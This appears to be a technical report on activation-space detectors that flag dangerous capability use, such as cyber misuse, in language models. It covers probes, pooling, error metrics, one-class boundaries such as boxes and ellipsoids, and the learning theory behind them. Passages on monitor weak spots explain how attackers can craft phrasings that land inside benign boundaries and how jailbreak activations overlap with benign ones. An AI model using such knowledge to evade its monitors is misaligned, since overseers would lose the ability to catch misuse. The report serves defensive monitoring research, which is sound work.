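# The geometry of activation-space detectors for dangerous capability use

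## What an activation detector does and how it errs

An activation-space detector is a small program that checks a large language model's internal numbers, while the model runs, for signs of dangerous capability use. Dangerous capability use is any interaction in which the model uses a skill that could cause grave harm, such as breaking into computer systems or designing a pathogen, for a harmful purpose. If the detector finds such signs, the operator can cut off the answer, pass the conversation to a slower and more careful reviewer, or steer the model towards a refusal.

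AI companies now run such monitors. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) puts activation probes at the bottom layer of the company's internal monitoring, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind has deployed them on Gemini. Cyber misuse has made these monitors urgent. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a model that found unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and an operating system kernel and built working exploits. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) links cyber-capable models to a general rise in attacks that October.

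An alternative to an activation detector is a second language model that reads every conversation. Kramár and colleagues point out that this could double the cost of the service if the second model is about as capable as the first. Using activations adds very little computation, because the monitored model computes them anyway. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, found that the simplest activation detectors performed about as well as a separate text classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra computation. Text may also be getting less informative. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that researchers at the AI company Anthropic and elsewhere worry about this, since newer models do more of their problem-solving without writing it down.

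### From a conversation to a vector

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, or vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers (some papers say blocks). Each layer computes something from a token's current vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds the result to the token's vector. This running vector is called the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe one of the smallest steps, in which a single neuron adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how strongly the neuron fires.

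In this report, an activation is the vector at one layer and one token, and its entries are its coordinates. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) remark in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that a person can't interpret such a list of numbers by looking at it. A detector therefore has to find the pattern by arithmetic.

Alfano and colleagues built their detector on Beam-501B-A23B, a model from Reflection AI. It reads the residual stream as it enters block 26, where each token has 5,120 coordinates. The median conversation in their test set has about 19,200 tokens, so it produces nearly 100 million numbers at that block alone. Builders choose the layer partly by trial. Kramár and colleagues use one from the middle of the model. Alfano's group tried blocks 23, 26 and 30 on held-out data, and the best choice differed between detector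 designs.

To decide whether an interaction falls inside or outside a boundary, the builder needs a single point for it, or at least a single score. Reducing thousands of tokens to that point or score is called pooling.

One option is to keep only the last token's activation. Each position can draw on everything before it, so the activation at the end of a request may usefully summarize the whole request. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), which tests detectors of malicious requests, tries to make the last activation more useful for classification by appending a 29-token classification instruction to the user's message and reading the activation where the instruction ends.

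Another option is to average over all the tokens. In tests of detectors that imitate a separate safety classifier, *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that averaging beat a pooling rule that learns which tokens to weight most. The learned rule did especially badly when one class was rare in the training data, and balancing the classes narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

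Averaging token scores can hide a short harmful passage in a long input. If ten consecutive harmful tokens in a 1,000-token conversation each score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is only 0.01. Taking the maximum instead gives 1, and Alfano and colleagues do this within each passage of a conversation. But a single token with an anomalously high score can then trigger the detector, and some of the harmless coding sessions in their tests exceed a million tokens. Kramár and colleagues test a compromise, a moving average that adds half of each new token's score to half of the previous average. The detector then uses the highest value this average reaches. The ten harmful tokens raise it to 0.999, while one stray token raises it only to 0.5.

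It also matters whether the detector averages the activation vectors or the token scores. The two methods give the same answer when the score is a weighted sum of the coordinates, because the average of the weighted sums equals the weighted sum of the averages. They can give different answers when the boundary is curved. Suppose the boundary is a ball around benign activations, and half of a conversation's tokens lie far outside it on one side and half equally far out on the opposite side. The average of the vectors is at the centre of the ball, so a detector that averages vectors would classify the conversation as benign even though every token lies outside.

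### Score, threshold and boundary

Every detector discussed below has a score and a threshold. The score is a rule f that turns an activation x into a single number, with higher numbers meaning more suspicious. The detector flags the interaction when f(x) is greater than the threshold τ. The boundary is the set of points where f(x) = τ.

The form of the score determines the shape of the boundary. A weighted sum of coordinates gives a flat boundary, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a hyperplane in more. If the score is the distance from some central point, the boundary is a sphere of radius τ. Raising the threshold moves the flat boundary towards the dangerous side or enlarges the sphere, so the detector flags less. It does not change how interactions rank by score, so a builder can fit the score on one set of data and choose the threshold on another, the calibration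 set.

*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes open-source software that reads chosen layers and token positions during generation. It can run a detector in the path of the output, so that a flag stops the request before the next token appears. It can also run the detector in parallel, which adds no delay to the response, but then a flag can't stop the request in time.

### Counting the mistakes

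A detector errs when it flags a benign interaction (a false positive) or fails to flag a dangerous one (a miss). The false positive rate is the share of benign interactions it flags. Recall is the share of dangerous interactions it flags, or one minus the miss rate. Judging a detector requires both numbers, because one that flags everything has perfect recall but a false positive rate of 100%.

Here are ten invented interactions, sorted by the score that an invented detector gives them.

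| Interaction | Class | Score | Flagged at 0.92 | Flagged at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy ransomware on a hospital network | dangerous | 0.95 | yes | yes |
| Write an exploit for the user's own test server | benign | 0.90 | no | yes |
| Steal passwords from a company's staff | dangerous | 0.80 | no | yes |
| Wipe the logs after a break-in | dangerous | 0.75 | no | yes |
| Build a self-spreading worm | dangerous | 0.70 | no | yes |
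| Explain how a buffer overflow works | benign | 0.40 | no | no |
| Patch a bug in a web server | benign | 0.30 | no | no |
| Sort a spreadsheet | benign | 0.20 | no | no |
| Plan a week of meals | benign | 0.10 | no | no |
| Write a birthday poem | benign | 0.05 | no | no |

At a threshold of 0.50, the detector catches all four dangerous interactions and flags one in six of the benign ones, a recall of 100% at a false positive rate of 17%. At 0.92, it flags no benign interactions and catches one of the four dangerous ones. Reporting the two rates together gives recall at a fixed false positive rate, the measure closest to what an operator cares about.

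AUROC summarizes a detector's performance without requiring a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous interaction scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table has 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of a dangerous and a benign interaction. The ransomware request scores higher than all six benign interactions, and each of the other three attacks scores higher than five, which makes 21 of 24 pairs and an AUROC of 0.875. This is fairly high, even though the detector misses three quarters of the attacks at its strict setting.

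A second detector might score three of the attacks above every benign request and the fourth above only three of the six. It also ranks 21 pairs correctly, but it can catch three of the four attacks with no false positives. Both detectors have an AUROC of 0.875 because AUROC gives equal weight to every part of the ranking. An operator whose traffic is overwhelmingly benign can use only the very top of the ranking.

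Real detectors behave this way too. Alfano and colleagues tested their activation detector on 1,000 harmful and 750 benign requests from CyberSecEval, a public collection of security test prompts. It had an AUROC of 0.962 but caught only 67.6% of the harmful requests at a strict threshold, set beforehand to flag at most 1% of benign conversations in other data. A text classifier built on the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had an AUROC of 0.953 and caught 52.7%. Recall figures are of little use for comparing detectors unless their false positive rates match, and here the activation detector flagged 15 of the 750 benign requests while the text classifier flagged only one. When the group recomputed AUROC over only the range where false positives stay below 10%, the text classifier scored higher, 0.893 to 0.867 (on a scale where chance is again 0.5).

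A change to a detector can also improve its overall ranking and its performance at low false positive rates by different amounts. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, adding a classification instruction improved the overall ranking of malicious over benign requests, even when the instruction named meaningless categories. Naming the real categories, malicious and benign, further improved performance at low false positive rates.

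False positives are especially hard to avoid in the cyber domain. Kramár and colleagues note that harmful prompts closely resemble common and valuable requests from people defending their own systems. Such requests, like the test-server one in the table, will cause most of a cyber detector's problems.

### Fitting the score with one class or two

Most activation detectors in use are trained probes, which are small classifiers fitted to activations labeled harmful or benign. The standard probe is logistic regression, which *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) takes as its starting point. It fits a weight for each coordinate, plus a constant, so that the weighted sum is high on the harmful examples and low on the benign ones. Because the fit uses both classes, the boundary falls somewhere between them.

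A one-class detector uses examples of only one class and draws a boundary around them. It flags whatever falls outside the boundary if that class is benign, or inside it if the class is dangerous. Engineers have long monitored helicopter gearboxes by enclosing the benign class, because they have many recordings of healthy gearboxes and few of catastrophic failures.

The usual justification for fitting a detector to benign activations alone is that harmful examples are scarce. Alfano and colleagues trained their probe on just over a million labelled passages, about 234,000 of them harmful. For hacking, a company can build such a dataset by running automated attackers against its own model. Examples are harder to collect for biological weapons, because they are themselves hazardous and few people may handle them. The same group says that extending its probe to biological weapons would require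 suitable training data, clear policies and separate evaluations. No examples exist of attacks that nobody has invented yet, but a boundary around benign activations might still catch a new attack if it produces unusual activations.

*Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, studies the case where a builder has a handful of positive examples and thousands of negative ones. With one to ten positives, training with many negatives made better use of the positives, on average, than training on a balanced set. Using a language model to generate more positives from the real ones helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. The tasks were detecting spam and dishonesty, which are very different from pathogen design, so the results may not apply there. Still, a builder with even five real attacks should probably try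 a trained probe before giving up on labels.

A builder who has no examples of dangerous use cannot measure how often the detector misses it. A boundary drawn around benign activations also flags unfamiliar activations whether or not they are dangerous, so a harmless request in a language absent from the benign examples may well fall outside it.

### Describing a cloud of activations

To enclose a set of activations, we have to describe where they lie and how they spread. If activations had only two coordinates, we could plot a few hundred benign ones as dots on paper. In this example, the dots form a cigar-shaped cloud tilted at 45 degrees. The mean, found by averaging each coordinate separately, is the centre of the cigar.

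The covariance matrix records the spread, and for two coordinates it is a two-by-two table. Two entries are the coordinates' variances. In this example both are 4, so each coordinate has a standard deviation, the square root of the variance, of 2. The other two entries are both the covariance, which measures how much the coordinates rise and fall together. Here it is 3.6, which means the coordinates are strongly linked and explains the tilt.

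Suppose a new point A lies two units above the mean on both coordinates, and a new point B lies two units above on one and two units below on the other. Both are one standard deviation out on each coordinate and the same straight-line distance from the mean, so neither measure distinguishes them. The covariance does, because it gives the spread in each direction. A lies along the length of the cigar, where the standard deviation is about 2.8, so it is an ordinary point. B lies across the width, where the standard deviation is about 0.63, so it is about 4.5 standard deviations out.

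The same cloud has two coordinates but an effective dimension close to one, because its variance is 7.6 along the length and 0.4 across the width, which puts 95% of the variation in a single direction. With 5,120 coordinates, the covariance matrix has about 13.1 million distinct entries, far more than a small collection of examples can determine.

A detector can use features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of raw coordinates. An SAE is a network that rewrites an activation as a long list of features, only a few of them active at once, from which it can approximately rebuild the original. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the residual stream, and according to the interpretability company Goodfire, these directions often match concepts a person would recognise. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* found that probes on SAE features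 outperformed probes on raw activations, so SAE features are a natural candidate for drawing boundaries too.

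## Choosing which activations to enclose

The builder of a one-class detector has to choose which class to enclose. The choice determines what goes wrong when the examples are incomplete, as they always are. If the boundary encloses benign use, any harmless use missing from the examples leads to false positives. For example, if a company collects its benign examples in spring and a new programming language becomes popular in summer, the detector may flag beginners who are learning the language.

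If the boundary encloses dangerous use, the detector can miss kinds of dangerous use that its examples leave out. For example, if the examples cover ransomware and password theft but not attacks on industrial machinery, the detector may let through the first attempt to sabotage a power station.

Gaps in the benign examples are easier to find and fix than gaps in the attack examples. Reviewers see the flagged conversations and can add the harmless ones to the collection, whereas a missed attack looks like any other conversation that the detector let through. But benign use is far more varied than attacks, since it includes everything else people do with the model, and it keeps changing.

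### A boundary around malicious requests

*TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) draws a boundary around malicious activations as part of a system for stopping jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. The paper collects activations from 10,000 malicious and 8,000 benign instructions, reduces each activation to 64 coordinates, and computes a mean and a covariance matrix for each class. The malicious region contains every point within a certain distance of the malicious mean, measured in standard deviations as in the cigar example. This measure is called the Mahalanobis distance, and it makes the region an ellipsoid.

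The group set the radius at the 0.9 quantile of the malicious distances, so a detector that flagged only activations within it would miss a tenth of the malicious examples, and probably a larger share of attacks that resemble none of them. A larger radius would enclose more attacks, but also more of the harmless requests near the edge.

Liu and colleagues use the region only to choose which eight layers to monitor. Their alarm score is the distance from the benign mean minus the distance from the malicious mean, averaged over those layers and smoothed over recent tokens. When the score stays above the threshold for three tokens in a row, a language model reviews the text and either stops the answer or lets it continue. Across four small models and 12 kinds of jailbreak, attacks succeeded about 5% of the time on average, compared with 52% to 75% on the undefended models.

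At the end of the prompt, jailbreak activations often overlap with those of benign requests, so a region fitted to openly malicious requests can exclude jailbreaks. The activations drift towards the malicious region only as the model writes its answer. This happens almost immediately in Vicuna-7B but takes more than 37 tokens in Llama-2-7B.

Harmless requests can also set off the alarm. On Vicuna-7B, the alarm triggered a check by the language model 0.06 times per ordinary instruction, but 0.47 times per question in a test set of safe questions on sensitive topics. The group had set the threshold at the 99.5th percentile of scores on benign validation data, aiming for a false positive rate of at most 0.5%. But on the benign test data, the false positive rate rose by 18.4 percentage points when the alarm acted alone, and by 1.0 point when the language model checked each alarm.

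### Whether a capability has a region of its own

Fitting a boundary around dangerous use requires examples of dangerous use. Liu and colleagues fitted their regions to instructions and left out harmful replies, because models often refuse malicious requests, and the replies are then missing or cut short. This makes it hard to enclose the use of a skill, since a model that declines to write ransomware produces activations for refusing rather than for writing it. Automated attackers can get past the refusals, but the examples then cover only the methods those attackers try. Specialized fields may also need their own examples. Liu and colleagues warn that their system may need recalibrating for biomedical use, the field in which a detector of pathogen design would have to work.

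Even a complete collection of attacks might not occupy a region of its own, because defenders use the same skills. Suppose a thief and a security tester both type "Write an exploit for this vulnerability" and nothing else. The model receives the same tokens and computes the same activations, so no boundary of any shape can separate them. A region can enclose exploit-writing, but it can separate attackers from defenders only to the extent that the conversation reveals their purpose. If 99 of every 100 exploit requests come from defenders, 99 of every 100 flags from a detector that recognizes exploit-writing perfectly will be false alarms.

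Enclosing benign use has the same problem. If the benign examples include the defenders' requests, the detector also accepts the same requests from attackers, and if the examples exclude them, it flags the defenders.

### The smallest region that holds the examples

Infinitely many boundaries enclose the same set of examples, from one that fits them tightly to one that contains the whole space. A common choice is the smallest. The minimum-volume set for a share such as 98% is the region with the least volume that holds at least that share of the enclosed class. Volume here means area when there are two coordinates and length when there is one. The region covers the places where the class is densest and leaves out those where it is sparsest.

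If the detector encloses benign activations in a region that contains 98% of them, its false positive rate is 2%. Its miss rate is the share of dangerous activations that fall inside the region. If dangerous activations are spread evenly over a space of volume V, a region of volume v contains a share v/V of them, so the smallest region that contains 98% of benign activations has the lowest miss rate.

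Without that even spread, the smallest region can be the worst choice. Suppose an activation has a single coordinate that runs from 0 to 10, and each group of benign requests is spread evenly over its own range. Everyday requests make up 96% of benign use and lie between 0 and 1. Legitimate security work makes up 2% and lies between 1 and 2. Requests in rare languages make up the last 2% and lie between 6 and 8. A detector that may flag 2% of benign use can flag either the security work or the rare-language requests. Enclosing everyday requests and security work takes a length of 2, while enclosing everyday and rare-language requests takes 3. The minimum-volume set therefore runs from 0 to 2, and the detector flags the rare-language requests.

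If attacks are spread evenly from 0 to 10, the minimum-volume set misses 20% of them and the alternative misses 30%. But if all the attacks lie between 1 and 2, among the security work they resemble, the minimum-volume set misses them all, while the alternative catches them all at the same false positive rate.

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best detector at a given false positive rate flags the points where the density of dangerous activations is highest relative to the density of benign ones. When the dangerous density is the same everywhere, these are the points where benign activations are rarest, which the minimum-volume set leaves out. When the dangerous density varies, the minimum-volume set is best only if ranking points by this ratio gives the same order as ranking them by how rare benign activations are.

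The same reasoning applies to a boundary around dangerous use, with the roles swapped. The share of dangerous activations it encloses is now the recall, and the smallest region has the fewest false positives only if benign activations are spread evenly. They are not spread evenly, because legitimate security work probably lies close to the attacks.

Volume also depends on the coordinates. Doubling a coordinate doubles every volume, so the smallest region stays the smallest. But a transformation that stretches some parts of the space more than others can change which region is smallest. Suppose the builder of the invented detector wants to shrink a few very large values and replaces each x with the base-2 logarithm of 1 + x. The security work now occupies a length of 0.58 and the rare languages only 0.36, so for the same benign data, the minimum-volume set keeps the rare languages instead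 and the detector flags the security work.

In statistics, a reference measure defines the size of a region. A builder who uses ordinary volume in some set of coordinates is in effect guessing that the other class is spread evenly in those coordinates, and the benign examples can't show whether that guess is right.

### What examples of one class can teach

Learning theorists have studied how much a procedure can learn from one class without such a guess. They call this positive-only learning, where "positive" means the enclosed class, whether benign or dangerous. The true region is an unknown member of a known family, such as all boxes or all balls. A learner is any procedure that turns examples into a region, and here it receives examples only from inside the true region. Its error is the share of all interactions, inside and outside the true region, that it misclassifies. The family is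 learnable if, for any target error and confidence, some fixed number of examples is enough to reach both, whatever the distribution of the data.

The standard method outputs the closure, which is the intersection of all members of the family that contain every example. Provided that the true region belongs to the family, it is one of those members, so the closure always lies inside it. A closure around benign use can therefore cause false positives but never misses, while one around dangerous use can cause misses but never false positives.

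Whether the remaining error shrinks as examples accumulate depends on how flexible the closures are. The usual measure of flexibility is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A family of sets shatters a set of points if, for every subset of the points, some member contains that subset and none of the other points. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if there is no largest. Intervals on a line have VC dimension 2, because they shatter any two points but never three, since no interval contains the outer two without the middle one.

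Gereb-Graus showed in 1989 that a family of sets is learnable from examples of one class exactly when the family of its finite intersections has finite VC dimension, according to *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026).

Boxes with sides parallel to the axes pass this test. The intersection of two boxes is a box, so intersecting adds no flexibility, and the closure of a sample is its bounding box. With d coordinates, the VC dimension is 2d. It can't be higher because, among any 2d + 1 points, we can choose at most 2d that include the lowest and highest value on each coordinate, and any box that contains those points also contains the rest. For activations with 5,120 coordinates, the VC dimension is 10,240. This is finite, but the number of examples the theory requires grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension.

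A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary, such as the region a logistic-regression probe flags. Half-spaces fail the test when there are two or more coordinates, because they intersect in polygons or their higher-dimensional relatives, which can have any number of sides. With one coordinate they pass, because they are half-lines, which intersect in intervals.

A million points on a circle illustrate the failure. Suppose the true region is a half-plane that contains all of them except one, z. Half of all interactions fall on z, and the other half are spread evenly over the remaining points. A learner with 1,000 examples has seen at most 1,000 points, and z could be any of the others. If the learner includes all the unseen points, it includes z and misclassifies half of all interactions. If it excludes them all, it misclassifies almost all of the other half. Including only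 some of them reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and the expected error stays close to one half. A larger sample doesn't help, because the circle can always hold more points.

The argument uses only the fact that a half-plane can leave out any one point on the circle while containing all the others. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026) describes a test based on this property. The test uses the 1-centred star number, which is the size of the largest set of points such that one member of the family contains them all and, for each point, another member leaves out only that point. This number equals the VC dimension of the smallest intersection-closed family containing the original one. If there is no largest set, the family isn't learnable from one class. The paper's example is the set of corners of a cube, since a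 half-space can cut off any one of them. A d-dimensional cube has 2^d corners.

Balls fail the same test in two or more dimensions. Suppose a disc covers any number of points on a circle and has the same centre as the circle. Moving the disc's centre slightly, directly away from any one of the points, makes that point the farthest from the centre. A radius just short of the distance to that point then excludes it and keeps all the others. Every ball is an ellipsoid, so ellipsoids fail too.

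Shapes made of several pieces fail even with a single coordinate. A union of two intervals can leave a tiny gap around any chosen point and include everything on either side. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (Attias, Blum and colleagues, 2025) calls such unions arguably the simplest family that isn't closed under intersection. A boundary around two separate clusters of activations is this kind of shape.

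Hanneke and colleagues also found that half-spaces become learnable if the learner can choose points and be told whether they belong to the region. For activations, each point would be an arbitrary list of 5,120 numbers that may not correspond to any conversation, so nobody could say whether it is dangerous.

### Detectors that must keep a given shape

The closure can be awkward to use as a detector. For half-spaces, it is the convex hull of the examples, the smallest convex region that contains them. Checking whether a new activation lies inside a hull of thousands of points takes far more computation than the one weighted sum needed to check a single half-space. A builder may therefore require the detector to belong to the family. Theorists call a learner proper if it only outputs detectors from the family.

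The rule makes some learnable families unlearnable. Ben-David and colleagues give an example with three points, 0, 1 and 2, and two candidate regions, {0, 1} and {0, 2}. Suppose every example is the point 0. The closure is {0}, which is safe, but a proper learner must output one of the two candidates, so it has to include either 1 or 2. The learner can't determine from the examples which candidate is right, and if half of all interactions fall on the point that doesn't belong, a wrong choice gives an error of one half.

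A proper learner can avoid this problem when it can choose at random among many candidates. Take the family of sets of whole numbers consisting of {1}, {2} and every set {1, 2, i} with i at least 3. A sample of many 1s and many 2s has the closure {1, 2}, which isn't in the family. But the learner can pick i at random from a long list of N numbers and output {1, 2, i}. This set will probably include one wrong number, but the chance of including any particular one is at most 1/N, so the expected error is small however the data are distributed.

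Ben-David and colleagues proved that this pattern is general. A family has a proper learner exactly when it has finite VC dimension and meets a condition they call uniform exterior separability. This condition requires every sample to have a list of candidates, all containing the sample, such that each point outside the closure appears in only a small fraction of the list. The list may have to grow as the permitted fraction shrinks, but its length may not depend on the sample. Natarajan had shown that a proper learner that never includes a wrong point needs every closure to be in the family. The result refutes his 1987 conjecture that the same holds for learners that may include some wrong points.

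Boxes meet the condition because their closures are boxes. Half-spaces, balls and ellipsoids with two or more coordinates have no learners at all, so they have no proper learners.

Picking from a list requires randomness, and some families have a proper learner only if it may use randomness. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026) shows that, for one family, the standard axioms of mathematics can't settle whether a proper learner without randomness exists. This result doesn't affect activations, because the family needs an enormous infinite space of points and a computer can store only finitely many different activations. The paper gives a complete answer for spaces that small.

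### Unlabelled traffic as the yardstick

The circle example depends on half of all interactions falling on a point the learner knows nothing about. An operator usually knows something about where interactions fall, because everyday traffic produces activations whether or not anyone labels them. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2025) studies what happens when the learner also receives unlabelled samples from a reference distribution.

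The reference data must adequately cover every region where the real data are common, but they don't have to match the real data. In the simplest version of the condition, the share of real data in any region is at most 1/σ times the share of reference data there, for some known σ between 0 and 1. If half of the reference sample is real data and half is junk, the condition holds with σ = 1/2. In the circle example, at least a quarter of that sample would have to be at z. A point that appears often in the reference sample but never among the examples is almost certainly outside the region to be enclosed.

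Under this condition, every family with finite VC dimension becomes learnable, including half-spaces, balls and ellipsoids. The method of Lee and colleagues searches for the member of the family that contains the fewest unlabelled points while still covering nearly all the examples. This is the minimum-volume rule with a count of reference samples in place of geometric volume. Taking logarithms or stretching the coordinates doesn't change the count, because the same points stay inside the transformed region. One search isn't always enough, so the method repeats it, each time discarding the unlabelled points that earlier regions excluded, and outputs the intersection of all the regions.

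The learner has to output an intersection, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose the examples are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the reference sample between −2 and 2. The true region might be everything above −1, with real data running from −2 to 1, or everything below 1, with real data running from −1 to 2. The learner receives the same samples in both cases. Whichever half-line it picks, it misclassifies a third of the data in one of the cases, while the interval from −1 to 1 makes no mistakes in either.

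For a builder with a few hundred known attacks and millions of unlabelled conversations, this suggests choosing the shape that covers the attacks and as little of the traffic as possible. Minimizing covered traffic is better than minimizing volume because it takes into account how many benign conversations the detector would flag. But the guarantee is weak when attacks are rare. If one interaction in 100,000 is dangerous, a detector that never flags anything has an error of only one in 100,000, so the target error has to be much smaller, say one in a million. The number of samples in the general guarantee grows with the inverse square of the target error, and for an error of one in a million that inverse square is a trillion.

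Giving attacks more weight doesn't avoid this problem. If the builder measures error on a hypothetical mixture that is half attacks, the reference sample has to include those attacks in a comparable proportion, and ordinary traffic doesn't. The guarantee doesn't cover kinds of attack that are absent from past traffic.

### From the theorems to real activations

The negative results rule out a guarantee that holds for every distribution, but an ellipsoid may still work well on the activations that a particular model produces. The distributions that defeat it are contrived, with half of all interactions at a single point at the edge of the region. However, attackers choose their own requests, and one who finds a phrasing that lands just inside a boundary around benign use can repeat it as often as they like. This makes the worst case more likely than in medical diagnosis, where nobody is trying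 to fool the test.

The positive results assume that the true region belongs to the family, which may not hold for activations. Nothing suggests that benign activations fill a box. In the cigar example, point B lies far outside the cloud but well within the bounding box of a few hundred benign points. A detector that used the box would let B through no matter how many benign examples the builder added. When defenders and attackers send the same request, no true region exists, because the same activation belongs to both classes.

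Ben-David and colleagues note that detecting unfamiliar inputs is closely related to positive-only learning. They cite results by Fang and colleagues that imply that, when no member of the family fits exactly, no method is guaranteed to approach the best available error in every case, even with unlimited data. Success then depends on whether the data meet further conditions.

If the builder fixes the centre and covariance matrix using one set of examples and uses a second set only to choose the radius, the candidate ellipsoids are nested. The intersection of any two is the smaller one, and the VC dimension is 1. The same is true of the regions defined by any fixed score when only the threshold remains to be chosen, whatever their shape. A modest number of examples in the second set is then enough to bound the fraction of the enclosed class that will fall outside the boundary, provided that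 future interactions resemble those examples. The fraction of the other class that falls inside still depends on the shape.

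## Boxes

A box detector stores the lowest and highest values of each coordinate among examples of the class it encloses. A box around the benign activations (1, 5), (2, 9) and (4, 6) runs from 1 to 4 in the first coordinate and from 5 to 9 in the second. The detector accepts (3, 8) because both coordinates lie within these ranges, and it flags (3, 10) because the second does not. If the box encloses dangerous use instead, the detector flags an activation only when every coordinate lies within its range.

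A box detector needs little storage or computation. With 5,120 coordinates, it stores 10,240 numbers and makes at most that many comparisons per activation. When a reviewer finds that a flagged conversation was harmless, the operator can widen the intervals to include it without going back to the old examples. Boxes can also be learned from examples of one class, unlike balls and ellipsoids. Changing a coordinate's units, or even taking its logarithm, doesn't change which activations fall inside the box, because the coordinate's values stay in the same order.

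### Boxes in image classifiers

Most research on box detectors concerns image classifiers. A network trained to recognize ten kinds of object assigns every picture to one of them, even if the picture shows something else. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) proposed monitoring the layers near the network's output to detect such pictures.

For each class, the method collects the activations of the training images that the network classified correctly. It groups these activations with k-means, which sorts points around a chosen number of centres, and draws one box around each group. When the network classifies a new image, the monitor accepts the answer if the image's activation lies in any of the predicted class's boxes. If the monitor covers several layers, the activation must pass this test at every layer.

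The group trained networks on some of the classes in four image collections and tested them on all the classes. For handwritten digits, grouping the activations of 60,000 training images took 159 seconds on a laptop, and drawing the boxes took 8 seconds. The monitor then checked 10,000 test images at four layers in about 2 seconds. An older method that recorded only which neurons were active took 17 seconds for a single layer and ran out of memory on a layer of 84 neurons.

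Henzinger and colleagues also tried other shapes. Balls worked badly because they have the same radius in every direction, while some neurons vary much more than others. Octagons are boxes with extra diagonal limits for each pair of coordinates, so they capture some of the correlation that boxes ignore. Boxes on four layers caught more unfamiliar digits than octagons on one layer, raised fewer false alarms and took 2 seconds instead of 121. The extra layers may explain much of that advantage. Octagons would also be impractical for a language model, since 5,120 coordinates form about 13 million pairs.

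Some boxes were too small because the group had too few examples. The traffic-sign collection had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, so the group widened those boxes by 10%. In a test on digits with five known classes, widening the boxes by 9% removed every false positive.

Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021) measured how much empty space the grouping removes in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*. They divided the single box around all the examples into a grid of equal cells and counted the cells that the smaller boxes touch. In their worked example, five points give a five-by-five grid, and two small boxes touch 7 of the 25 cells. The other 18 cells, 72% of the large box, are empty space that the single box would have accepted.

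They also drew boxes around the activations of misclassified images. If a new activation lies in both kinds of box, the monitor outputs "uncertain". They built 480 monitors for a digit classifier, one for each combination of ten digits, four layers and 12 grouping settings, and tested them on 10,000 digits and 10,000 pictures of clothing. At the output layer, the monitors rarely rejected a digit but accepted many of the clothing pictures. Smaller groups reduced these misses for six of the digits, but the setting made no difference for the other four. Groups can also be too small, because a box around a single example accepts only that example.

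Wu and colleagues describe a later system from Henzinger's group that refers unfamiliar inputs to a person and retrains the network on new classes. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) automates the design and evaluation of such monitors.

The original boxes only accept or reject, which gives the operator no threshold to adjust. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a score that counts how many coordinates lie outside their intervals, taking the lowest count among the predicted class's boxes. An activation that falls just outside one interval out of thousands gets a score of 1, and the operator can decide how high a score must be for rejection. A second version adds up how far the coordinates lie outside their intervals.

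The same group also combined several layers in one box. For a classifier with 100 classes, a box on the second-to-last layer alone had an AUROC of 0.835 on images very different from the training data, such as handwritten digits and textures. Adding measurements from the convolutional layers raised it to 0.880. But the same change lowered AUROC from 0.796 to 0.775 on images that resembled the training data, and a cyber detector's hardest cases also resemble its training data.

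These monitors check only the boxes for the class that the image classifier predicts. A language model doesn't provide such a class, so a builder has to either put all benign use in one box or sort it into groups and accept an activation that lies in any group's box.

### How often a fresh example falls outside

The false positive rate of a box around benign use has a simple upper bound. On one coordinate, n benign examples and one fresh benign activation from the same source give n + 1 values, each equally likely to be the largest. The fresh value therefore exceeds all the others with probability at most 1/(n + 1), and ties can only lower this probability. The same bound applies to its falling below all the others, so it falls outside the interval spanned by the examples with probability at most 2/(n + 1).

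With d coordinates there are d chances to leave. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so:

P(a fresh example falls outside the box) ≤ 2d/(n + 1)

With 4,096 coordinates and 200,000 examples, the bound is 8,192/200,001, or about 4%. With only 20 coordinates, it drops to about 0.02%. A builder using 5,120 coordinates needs slightly more than a million examples to get the bound down to 1%.

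The argument holds for a cloud of any shape. It also applies to a detector that checks every token and flags a conversation if any token leaves the box. Each conversation then contributes its highest and lowest values on each coordinate, and n is the number of conversations, regardless of their length.

If the box encloses dangerous use, the same formula gives an upper limit on the miss rate. With 500 known attacks and 20 coordinates, the detector misses at most 8% of further attacks of the same kinds. With 5,120 coordinates, the limit is above 100%, so it provides no guarantee.

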